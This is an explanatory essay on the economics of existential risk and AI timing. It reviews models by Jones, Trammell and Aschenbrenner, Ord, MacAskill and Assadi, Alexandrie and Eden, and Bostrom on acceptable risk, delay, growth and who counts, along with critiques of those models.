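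1/[1 + (*η* − 1)*L*] × 1/[1 + (*η* − 1)*g*₀/*k*],

where *L* is today's value of a year of life, 6. The discount rate is now back in the formula. The next table shows how much it matters when *η* is 2.

| Combined rate *k* | Acceptable risk, no other growth | Acceptable risk, 2% growth anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 14% | 7% |
| 0.1% a year | 14% | 0.7% |
| 0.001% a year | 14% | one in 14,000 |
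| one in a million a year | 14% | one in 140,000 |

With 2% growth, people would approach the ceiling on welfare within a few centuries even without AI. Their total shortfall before then equals only about eight years of present-day welfare. Infinite consumption now would spare them that shortfall, so it is a near-term gain even though the extra consumption never ends. The acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does.

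*‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* changes Jones's first model by adding 2% growth outside the period of AI use and letting the danger unfold over time. In one case, these changes shorten the best period of use from 37 years to 15, and in another they make any use of the AI a mistake. The effect is smaller when the AI brings 30% growth, since ordinary growth adds little for people who are already very rich.

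With logarithmic utility, greater patience can raise the acceptable risk rather than lower it. If consumption grows at 10% a year forever with AI and at 2% without it, the gap in welfare keeps widening, and the acceptable risk rises from about 36% when *k* is 2% to about 75% when *k* is 0.1%. But neither growth rate can last for billions of years. Suppose consumption on both paths stops growing at 10^23 times today's level. It reaches that limit in about 530 years with AI and about 2,650 years without it. The gain from growing faster is then worth about 950 years of life at the limit. Over a billion years with no discounting, that gain justifies a risk of only about one in a million.

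### Longer lives

Jones finds that the acceptable risk of extinction is much higher if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. In the second model, people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI that brings 10% growth also halves that rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when *η* is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when *η* is 3.

Extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does. They are in the same units as the loss from extinction, since a death from cancer is as much a loss as a death caused by AI. Most of the increase comes from a fall in the effective discount rate, which includes the death rate, from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future a third more valuable, which is enough to justify a 25% risk of extinction even if consumption does not change.

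Greater patience raises the acceptable risk further. When Jones lowers the discount rate until the effective rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, the acceptable risk passes 90%. Jones (2025) repeats in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, which is mainly about safety budgets, that large risks remain acceptable even with a social discount rate of zero.

This result depends on population growth. Birth rates stay the same in the model, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. Jones also gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population eventually doubles, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. The time horizon doesn't affect this limit, because a future with twice as many people at every date is worth twice as much however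 long it lasts.

Both cases assume that the world has room for the extra people. If resources limit the population, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived may not change. They also assume that the gain would never have come without AI. If ordinary medicine would have doubled lifespans 500 years later, AI adds only 500 years of larger population. That gain justifies a risk of up to 2.5% over a 10,000-year horizon, and up to one in four million over a billion years.

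Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Those people would accept less risk.

### Can improving the future rival saving it?

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi argue that some decisions this century could permanently change how good the future is. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they criticise a rule that Bostrom calls maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

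They divide an action's value into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. If an action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′, it adds

(*P*′ − *P*)*K* + *P*′(*K*′ − *K*).

The part before the plus sign comes from making survival more likely, and the rest from making a surviving future better or worse.

In their main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making every later year 5% less valuable. With *K* at 100, the lower risk adds 1 and the less valuable future subtracts 5. Someone who followed maxipok would support the government and leave the world worse off in expectation, whatever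 the horizon.

The example depends on the damage lasting. Suppose the world government has a one-in-10,000 chance of collapsing each year, after which life returns to normal. The government would then last 10,000 years on average, and the loss would equal 500 years of welfare. Removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth more than avoiding that loss if the future is worth over 50,000 years of welfare.

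MacAskill and Assadi give two reasons to think some effects could last that long. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against backups. Groups that settle other stars might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, which would make the first division of space permanent. They think something of this kind is at least as likely to become fixed this century as humanity is to go extinct. That is a judgement about technology nobody has built, and the horizon cancels only if the effect lasts about as long as humanity does.

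### Are futures either near-best or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would still be a good rule if almost every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. Nobody could then make a surviving future 5% better or worse, so the only useful thing to do would be to shift probability from the near-worthless futures to the near-best ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this view dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

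Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best path. Very rich people gain little from more consumption, so even a weak wish to do good might guide most of their spending. MacAskill and Assadi reply that such people could be wrong about what is good, and might build endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator could also learn what is good and still not care.

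Another argument is that value may have an upper limit low enough for any decent future to come close to it. A hundred billion happy people living in peace on an unspoiled Earth might be nearly as good as anything could be. But a limit on badness is much less plausible. If there is none, futures containing suffering could vary enormously in value, so they would not fall neatly into two groups.

The best use of resources might produce a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. A civilization that missed it would then lose nearly all the possible value. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether this is true, but they argue that different groups might divide the resources. If those who seek the best use control 30% of the stars, the future gets about 30% of the possible value, and a small change in their share changes the total.

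One reader, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version of the paper, defends a weaker form of dichotomy. The reader argues that most changes that could become permanent and lead humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the possible value, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. The reader also points out that Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so critics need to show that people would do better with another rule, not just that exceptions exist. Another reader argues that if thousands of groups divide up space, their differences will average out, and it will be hard for anyone to change the total.

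The weaker view is a reasonable defence of maxipok, but it does not imply that extinction is the only thing to avoid. A permanent change that removes 90% of the future's value is nine tenths as bad as ruin, even though people would survive it. A government comparing policies would need to include the chance of such changes under each policy.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars assumed that the survivors of the smaller one could rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) point out that recovery depends on how many children the survivors choose to have, and they compare three models of how people make that choice.

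- In a social model, custom determines family size. A catastrophe that kills half the population leaves it half as large as it would otherwise have been, for as long as the customs last.
- In a Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until numbers recover.
- In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, two effects compete. Survivors are richer and can afford more children, but labour is scarce and wages are high, so time spent raising children costs more.

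Using standard values for the Barro–Becker model, Alexandrie and Eden calculate that the population partly recovers if a catastrophe kills less than about 13% of people. If it kills more than that, but not everyone, the eventual loss is proportionally larger than the original one. They warn against relying on these particular numbers.

More generally, in the social and Barro–Becker models, a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion permanently lowers the population. If a war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, houses and machines, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages and wealth per person do not change, and neither does the number of children people choose to have, so the population stays at half of what it would have been.

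Parfit's comparison would reverse if, after a war that killed 99% of people, the population stayed at 1% of its former size forever. Assuming that value is proportional to the number of people, the war would destroy 99% of the future's value, and extinction would destroy only the remaining 1%. Lengthening the future multiplies both losses equally, so it doesn't change which is larger.

Alexandrie and Eden also ask where a philanthropist who cares about all generations should spend money. They assume that governments already spend on each danger until an extra pound spent on any of them would prevent the same expected loss of present lives. The philanthropist should then divide the percentage of all lives, present and future, that a disaster would destroy by the percentage of present lives it would destroy. This ratio is 1 both for extinction, where each percentage is 100%, and for a war that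 permanently halves the population, where each is 50%. Preventing the war is therefore as cost-effective as preventing extinction, even though extinction is twice as bad.

By the same reasoning, saving lives today could permanently enlarge the population. Alexandrie and Eden consider spending about $5,000 on malaria nets for each life saved, plus $40,000 on new capital for each survivor. If there will be 10^24 future lives, $100 spent this way would add about 2.75 × 10^11 more, around 1,000 times the estimate they cite for spending on biosecurity. They do not take the figure literally, since it holds only if the Barro–Becker model applies indefinitely.

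That requirement gets harder to meet as the horizon lengthens. A population that grows by only 0.01% a year would be 10^43 times as large after a million years, so it would reach a resource limit long before then. One that shrinks by 0.01% a year would die out. A permanent halving is possible only if the population stays very close to a constant size without resource limits holding it there.

If resources ultimately limit the population, the survivors' descendants can catch up. A population that took 10,000 years to recover from a halving would lose at most 5,000 years' worth of welfare, which is one part in 200,000 of a steady billion-year future. Permanent losses would then come from damage to the resources. For example, if farmland limits the population, permanently destroying a tenth of the farmland would leave a tenth fewer people at every later date.

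## How long is it worth waiting to lower the risk?

Someone who faces a risky change can often put it off while people make it safer. Suppose a new technology would open up a long and good future. It has a chance *p*₀ of causing ruin if people introduce it now, and a lower chance *p*₁ if they wait *D* years. Each year of delay loses a share *ℓ* of the future, for example because some resources move out of reach. Humanity also faces a hazard rate *h* while it waits. Waiting is better when

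(1 − *p*₁) × *e*^(−(*ℓ* + *h*)*D*) > 1 − *p*₀.

If all these risks are small, this becomes

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *D* × (*ℓ* + *h*).

A delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a certain threshold. To find the threshold, add the yearly loss *ℓ* to the hazard rate and multiply by the length of the delay in years. The value of the future cancels out because ruin and delay both take a fraction of it. A longer horizon can still favour waiting by making *ℓ* smaller. Ten years is a tenth of a future that lasts a century, but only a 100-millionth of one that lasts a billion years.

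The rule treats welfare during the wait as negligible compared with welfare afterward. It also gives no special weight to people who die during the wait, an omission that matters much more if only people alive now count.

### What disappears during a delay

The expansion of the universe gives one estimate of *ℓ*. Ord calculates that the volume of space within humanity's reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, or three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These percentages are much the same for ships travelling at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

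In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects a "grand strategy of haste". A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of reaching the launch date by more than one part in 5 billion. The EA Forum's encyclopedia article on Bostrom's idea of astronomical waste reaches a similar figure from a much rougher argument. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if natural processes were destroying more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential value each year.

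Waiting may also allow a civilization to build faster probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate that self-copying, fission-powered probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and fusion-powered ones launched at 80% of the speed of light about 762 million. A probe's speed depends mainly on how it brakes, since it has to carry the fuel for stopping. On Ord's figures, a civilization that waited 10 billion years for the fusion probes would lose about four fifths of those 762 million galaxies but still reach about 150 million, more than if it had launched the fission probes at once.

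That assumes the civilization survives the wait and that the settlements can last equally long whenever they begin. If they had to end at a fixed date a billion years from now, each year of delay would shorten them by a year, and *ℓ* would be about one in a billion. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years of delay for one percentage point of risk is based on this rate.

### The danger of staying put

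Natural disasters could end humanity while it waits. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's survival so far to estimate how high this risk could be. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction were one in 14,000 each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the researchers consider higher rates almost impossible. At one in 87,000, it would be about 10%. The genus *Homo* has lasted some 2 million years, and the yearly risk that would give it a 10% chance of surviving that long is one in 870,000.

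This method may understate the risk because nobody can observe their own extinction. Anyone who studies the record will find that their ancestors survived, even if the danger was severe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the result. Suppose the risk of extinction had been 0.1% a year, and a species took a million years on average to become able to study its past. The few species that succeeded would mostly have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their record would be much shorter than ours. In the researchers' simplest model, accounting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias could be severe only if species took an almost fixed amount of time to become observers, which the researchers find implausible.

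These limits do not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers our ancestors did not face. For human-made dangers, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a rate of about 0.1% a year, which they take from Stern. No long record of survival supports that figure. The table shows what each rate would imply by itself.

| Source of loss | Yearly rate | Cost of a ten-year delay | Longest delay worth a cut of one percentage point |
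|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies moving out of reach | one in 5 billion | one in 500 million | 50 million years |
| Settlements that end on a fixed date | one in a billion | one in 100 million | 10 million years |
| Natural extinction, at the upper limit | one in 870,000 | one in 87,000 | 8,700 years |
| Human-made ruin | 0.1% | 1% | 10 years |

If the last rate is even roughly right, almost all of the loss from waiting comes from background danger. The other losses matter only for a civilization that is already very safe.

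The risk rate to use is the one people would face during the delay. Ord's one-in-six estimate for this century is too high for this purpose, because part of it comes from technologies nobody has built yet, such as AI far more capable than people. A general pause would postpone those dangers along with the benefits.

Delay loses much less than the table shows unless going ahead also reduces the background danger. Suppose yearly welfare stays at *v* after the change, while the hazard rate goes from *h* to *s*. The future after the change is then worth *v*/*s*, and the welfare from a year of waiting is a fraction *s* of that value. The net loss from a year's delay is therefore about *h* − *s* of the future's value. If the new technology would lower the hazard rate from 0.1% to almost nothing, waiting ten years loses about 1% of that value. If it would lower the rate only to 0.09%, the loss is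 about 0.1%. Someone who thinks the technology would bring lasting safety therefore has strong reasons both to make it safe and not to delay it for long.

### When to stop waiting

People usually find the easiest ways to reduce a risk first, so each further year of delay may reduce it less than the one before. The best time to go ahead is when the risk reduction from another year would be worth only as much as the gains lost by waiting.

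For example, suppose the new technology has a 10% chance of causing ruin today, and safety research halves that chance every 20 years. Waiting the first year cuts the risk by about a third of a percentage point. After 40 years, waiting another year cuts it by less than a tenth of a point. The next table gives the best delay for different rates of loss, assuming the technology would end the background danger.

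| Yearly loss while waiting | Best delay | Risk from the technology by then | Total loss, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 5 billion | 481 years | one in 170 million | one in 10 million |
| one in 870,000 | 231 years | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 37 years | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.22% | 15 years | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.39% or more | none | 10% | 10% |

The best delay changes much less than the yearly loss does, because the risk from the technology falls exponentially. The first two rates differ by a factor of almost 6,000, but their best delays differ only by a factor of two. At the human-made rate of 0.1%, the government should wait for decades but then accept a risk of 2.8%, because holding out for near-perfect safety would expose humanity to more danger than it removed.

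These delays are worthwhile only if someone does the safety research. If nobody does, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and waiting only adds danger. The delays also depend on the halving time. If the risk halved only every 100 years, the first year would cut it by less than 0.07 of a percentage point, and a background rate of 0.1% would rule out any delay.

Waiting can also earn a return. Philip Trammell has argued that donors who are more patient than the rest of the market may do more good by investing their money and giving it away later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund grows by 63% in ten years, while a background risk of 0.1% a year lowers its expected value by only about 1%. This growth helps only if each pound still buys about as much safety when the donor spends it. If the most dangerous change comes in five years, a donor who waits ten will miss the chance to make it safer.

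### Why stopping for good may not be safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that permanently halting technological progress would make ruin inevitable if existing technologies carry any constant risk. They define the cumulative risk, *X*, as the area under a graph of the hazard rate over all future time. The chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*).

If the hazard rate is 0.1% now and falls by 1% of its level each year, *X* is 0.1 and the chance of avoiding ruin is 90%. If the rate stays at 0.1%, *X* is infinite and the chance is zero. A falling hazard rate is not always enough, because if it falls only in inverse proportion to time, the cumulative risk still grows without limit.

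Even if ruin is inevitable, it may be a long way off. A stagnant world with a one-in-a-million chance of ruin each year would last a million years on average, which could be longer than a world that kept taking new risks would last. The strongest case against stagnation is therefore that current dangers are high or that progress could make humanity much safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then ask how the speed of progress affects the cumulative risk. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and society passes through every level in turn. Each level adds its hazard rate times the number of years society spends there. A level with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 to the cumulative risk if it lasts 50 years, and 0.05 if it lasts 25.

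Faster progress can therefore make the near future more dangerous but the whole future safer, because people reach the risky stages sooner and also leave them sooner. If humanity is heading for lasting safety, any speed-up that affects all technologies equally lowers the cumulative risk. If it is not, ruin comes eventually at any speed. To illustrate, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century's dangers again.

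### How wealth might buy safety

None of this explains why the hazard rate should fall. In a second model, society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Let *A* be the most that technology would allow people to consume, and let *x* be the share they actually consume. The hazard rate is

*h* = *cA*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *c* is a constant, *α* measures how much new technology adds to the danger, and *β* measures how much people can reduce it by consuming less than they could.

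Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *β* is greater than *α*. A society that kept consumption fixed and spent all its economic growth on safety could then always reduce the hazard rate. If *β* were smaller than *α*, people could avoid ruin only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

At first people are poor, so extra consumption is valuable and they sacrifice nothing for safety, and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, while their lives remain at least as valuable as before. Eventually it makes sense to spend more and more on safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have used a similar model to explain why pollution might rise and then fall as countries grow richer.

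Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on *η*, the curvature of utility. On the best path, the welfare gained from a 1% rise in consumption must equal the expected welfare lost from a 1% rise in the hazard rate. If *η* is above 1, that gain shrinks towards zero as people get richer, but the value of the future levels off, so the hazard rate has to shrink too. It falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. If *η* is 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/time, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk finite. If *η* is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero.

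In an example with *η* at 1.5 and 2% technological growth, the hazard rate is about 0.1% today. It rises to a peak of just under 0.2% in roughly 2049 and eventually falls by about 0.4% of its level each year. In this example, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding human-made ruin forever. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year pause at today's hazard rate would lower it by about as much.

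Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these numbers to make the pattern easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast. But the example shows that safety can require a lot of growth. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the power would have to be greater than five for humanity to have any chance of lasting forever. The planner also discounts the future at 2% a year, so the fall in risk does not depend on unusual concern for distant generations.

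### When faster progress adds to the danger

The models so far contain only state risk, which comes from staying in a dangerous condition, such as keeping nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from taking a new step, as when Los Alamos scientists worried that their bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Spending less time in a dangerous condition reduces state risk, but taking the same steps faster does not necessarily reduce transition risk.

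In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ*. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*ζ* but halves the time needed for the same progress, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 1, each experiment has the same risk whenever it happens, and speed doesn't affect the total. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. Faster progress might raise the total risk if rushed researchers make more mistakes, or if several new dangers at once overwhelm the people trying to control them.

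A good policy response can make speed less dangerous, because people have more reason to spend on safety when the risk at a given time is higher. With the numbers in the earlier example, a brief speed-up after safety spending has begun lowers the total risk as long as *ζ* is below 5. This result assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't fit this assumption, since every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model is far from a thorough study of transition risk.

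If all risk comes from transitions, stopping completely is safest, even where slowing down is not, because a society that slows down still takes all the later steps eventually, while one that stops never does. With both transition risk and state risk, the safest speed is somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the December 2025 version of the paper as saying that this speed stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

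Suppose the world must pass through a stage that takes 50 years at normal speed, with a state risk of 0.1% a year. The next table adds transition risk, with *ζ* = 2. At normal speed, the transitions add either 0.02 or 0.2 to the cumulative risk.

| Speed of progress | Chance of ruin, low transition risk | Chance of ruin, high transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 19% | 22% |
| Half | 10% | 18% |
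| Normal | 7% | 22% |
| Double | 6% | 35% |

The safest speed is about 1.6 times normal if the transition risk is low and half of normal if it is high. Caution therefore calls for slowing down in the high-risk case (the right-hand column), although 2PM, a business newsletter, takes the paper to mean that it never does. The Trammell and Aschenbrenner abstract claims only that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Above that rate, people have to choose between faster growth and a lower risk of ruin.

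A similar problem arises if the world is fairly safe now and the danger would rise steeply before it fell. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argues that stagnation might then be better than climbing the "risk mountain". Over an endless future, any constant risk is eventually fatal, so going through the more dangerous period offers the only chance of survival. Over a billion years, however, a stagnant world with a hazard rate of one in 10 billion per year would have a 90% chance of surviving, and would have little reason to accept that danger.

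### Does progress bring the end closer?

When *ζ* is 1, the speed of progress affects when transitions cause ruin, but not whether they do. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord imagines a brief burst of progress that leaves science, the economy, culture and everything else a year ahead of where they would have been. If quality of life keeps improving, every later year is better than it would have been. But humanity will end at some point, and the value of the advance depends on whether it also brings that end a year closer.

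If the end date is fixed, as it might be by the Sun or an asteroid, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final quality, which may be much higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity skips that year and gets nothing in return. This could happen if people eventually invent something that destroys them, use up their resources, or let their institutions decay. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

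Let *q*₀ be the quality of life now, *q*₁ its final level, and *e* the chance that the end moves forward with progress. The expected value of getting a year ahead is

(1 − *e*) × *q*₁ − *q*₀.

If life at the end will be ten times as good as now, getting ahead is worthwhile unless *e* is above 90%. If it will be only twice as good, the limit is 50%. Ord does not say which kind of end is more likely. He argues that economists usually miss the question because they discount later welfare or assume an endless future, in which there is always another year to replace the one that people skip.

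Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but Ord points out that there is little natural extinction risk to remove. His argument concerns only small shifts in timing, so it does not show that stopping progress would be better than continuing it.

The same calculation applies in reverse to a society deciding whether to wait. Waiting a year loses *q*₁ − *q*₀ if the end date is fixed and gains *q*₀ if the end date also moves back a year. Either amount is a tiny share of a very long future, at most about one part in a million over a million steady years, so a small change in the chance of ruin would matter more.

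### Bad policy and selective delay

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, safety spending follows the best plan for everyone, but real governments may not follow that plan. Carl Shulman raised this objection in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the research. He argued that the model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world.

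The difference could be large. Suppose the world is split into five equal blocs, and each pays for its own safety measures but counts only the benefits to its own people. Each bloc then values a cut in the risk of ruin at a fifth of its full worth. With the other numbers in the earlier example unchanged, the hazard rate would keep rising for about 50 more years and peak at around 0.5%. The chance of avoiding ruin would drop from 65% to about 27%. Even that estimate may be too hopeful, because it leaves out rivals who take extra risks to get ahead of each other.

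Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They have also partly addressed an earlier criticism by Thorstad. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, he objected that the 2020 version of their model treated consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard rate directly. But they still assume that a rich enough society can always buy more safety without consuming less, and Thorstad's doubts about technological dangers apply to that assumption too.

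The result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve at a fixed pace, dividing the hazard rate by the square of time. If dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative risk is finite. If dangerous technology speeds up and grows with time to the power 1.5, but safeguards do not speed up, the cumulative risk is infinite and ruin is certain.

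Governments can often avoid this by treating technologies differently, for example by supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes diseases more dangerous. Ord calls this differential progress. He adds that if speeding up everything would be harmful but speeding up some things would help, speeding up only the rest is probably even worse.

Delaying one technology usually loses less than delaying all of them, because work on other dangers can continue. In the waiting rule, *h* is then only the part of the hazard rate that the delayed technology would have removed. Suppose the background hazard rate is 0.1% a year and the technology would have eliminated a tenth of it. A ten-year delay loses about 0.1% of the future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the technology's own risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the technology would have eliminated nearly all the background danger,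 the delay has to cut its risk by about 1 percentage point, the same as a general pause.

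## What changes if only people alive now count?

The waiting rule gives no weight to deaths during a delay, as long as humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway, those deaths are the main harm of waiting.

Bostrom's 2003 paper on astronomical waste explains why very few future people "will exist anyway". A decision big enough to change the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, so someone born under one policy would typically never have existed under the other. Neither policy therefore leaves that person worse off. Fetuses and fertilised eggs are an exception.

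The horizon therefore shrinks to the remaining lives of people now alive, which Bostrom put at about 40 years on average. *V* is about 40 years of present-day welfare. A gain worth one year breaks even at a 2.5% risk of ruin. The policy with a one-in-a-million risk has an expected loss of 21 minutes, so the government should adopt it. Bostrom compared the loss of 40 years from each of six billion lives with poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

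Technology could halt ageing in time for some people now alive to benefit from the settlement of space, and Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance below 1%. If extra years of life keep their value, even a 1% chance of living for billions of years would be worth an enormous amount to each person. But people can lose that chance by dying of old age as well as in a catastrophe. So a utilitarian who counts only people alive now has to balance safety against speed, instead of always putting safety first, as they should if they counted everyone who might ever live.

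### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out that balance for AI. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table but will die soon without the operation, and success would bring many healthy years. Bostrom prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, which endangers someone who would otherwise be safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and most diseases.

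The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

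(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

The 97% limit depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as one next year. With a pure time preference of 0.5% a year, as in the British Treasury's guidance, the limit drops to 81%. At 3%, it drops to 44%.

### How long should living people wait?

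A patient might postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available, and people might postpone superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *P* the risk that a launch kills everyone. If safety research lowers *P* at a rate *λ*, the best time to launch is when

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *λ*).

Another year of research saves more expected life than is lost to that year's deaths only while the risk is above that level. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years.

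The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. The columns differ in the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Assumptions about life-years | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count equally | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
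| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns to extra years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of a very long life much more than the value of the next few decades. The prospect of a better life after the launch favours speed. Diminishing returns make people more cautious, much as risk aversion would, because ten more years matter less to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390 than to someone who would otherwise die at 30. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

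The length of life after the launch has surprisingly little effect on the best delay. With no discounting and 10% yearly progress, replacing the 1,400 years with an endless life shortens the delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Someone who dies while waiting loses the same long life as someone who dies in the catastrophe, so lengthening that life raises both losses. If all generations count, however, a longer future strengthens the case for delay.

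The model probably overstates the harm from short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the population. Bostrom's constant annual rate of 2.5% is about three times as high because it spreads the risk of death evenly over life, when most of that risk comes in old age. The true rate for people now alive will rise as they get older. At a constant 1.5%, the best delay in the 9.4-year example would be nearly 14 years.

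Safety research may also speed up once there is a finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, researchers with such a system reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for another year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This advice depends on the assumed early burst of progress. If researchers can test the system, they should launch sooner when it passes and later when it fails.

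### Whose interests, and whose consent?

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, and nobody can simply choose the launch date. A badly designed pause might push research into secret or military projects, come too early to be useful, or become permanent.

Living people also have different interests. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people have more time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching earlier, but medical progress without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they would expect a 50-year delay to carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does at present death rates.

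In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds counting only people alive now irresponsible, even though Bostrom states this restriction openly. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and fears that policymakers will treat Bostrom's results as advice.

Häggström also objects that, even if only living people count, many of them care about what happens after they die, and Bostrom's model mostly leaves such preferences out. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives and friends, but suggests that it roughly cancels out because young and old care about each other. That reply does not cover people who want humanity to continue. Häggström also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but anyone who claims that a model serves people's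 interests should at least check what those people want.

Häggström also notes that Bostrom never discusses consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks instead that a solid majority of the world's population agree. The surgery comparison makes Bostrom's omission more awkward, because surgeons normally need the patient's permission, however good the odds.

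### Large safety budgets without future generations

People who count only the living still have good reason to pay for safety. In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much the United States should spend to reduce its risk of causing extinction. In an earlier paper, Jones found that people might accept large risks from AI if it also lowered ordinary death rates. The two papers are compatible because people can accept a risk and still pay to reduce it.

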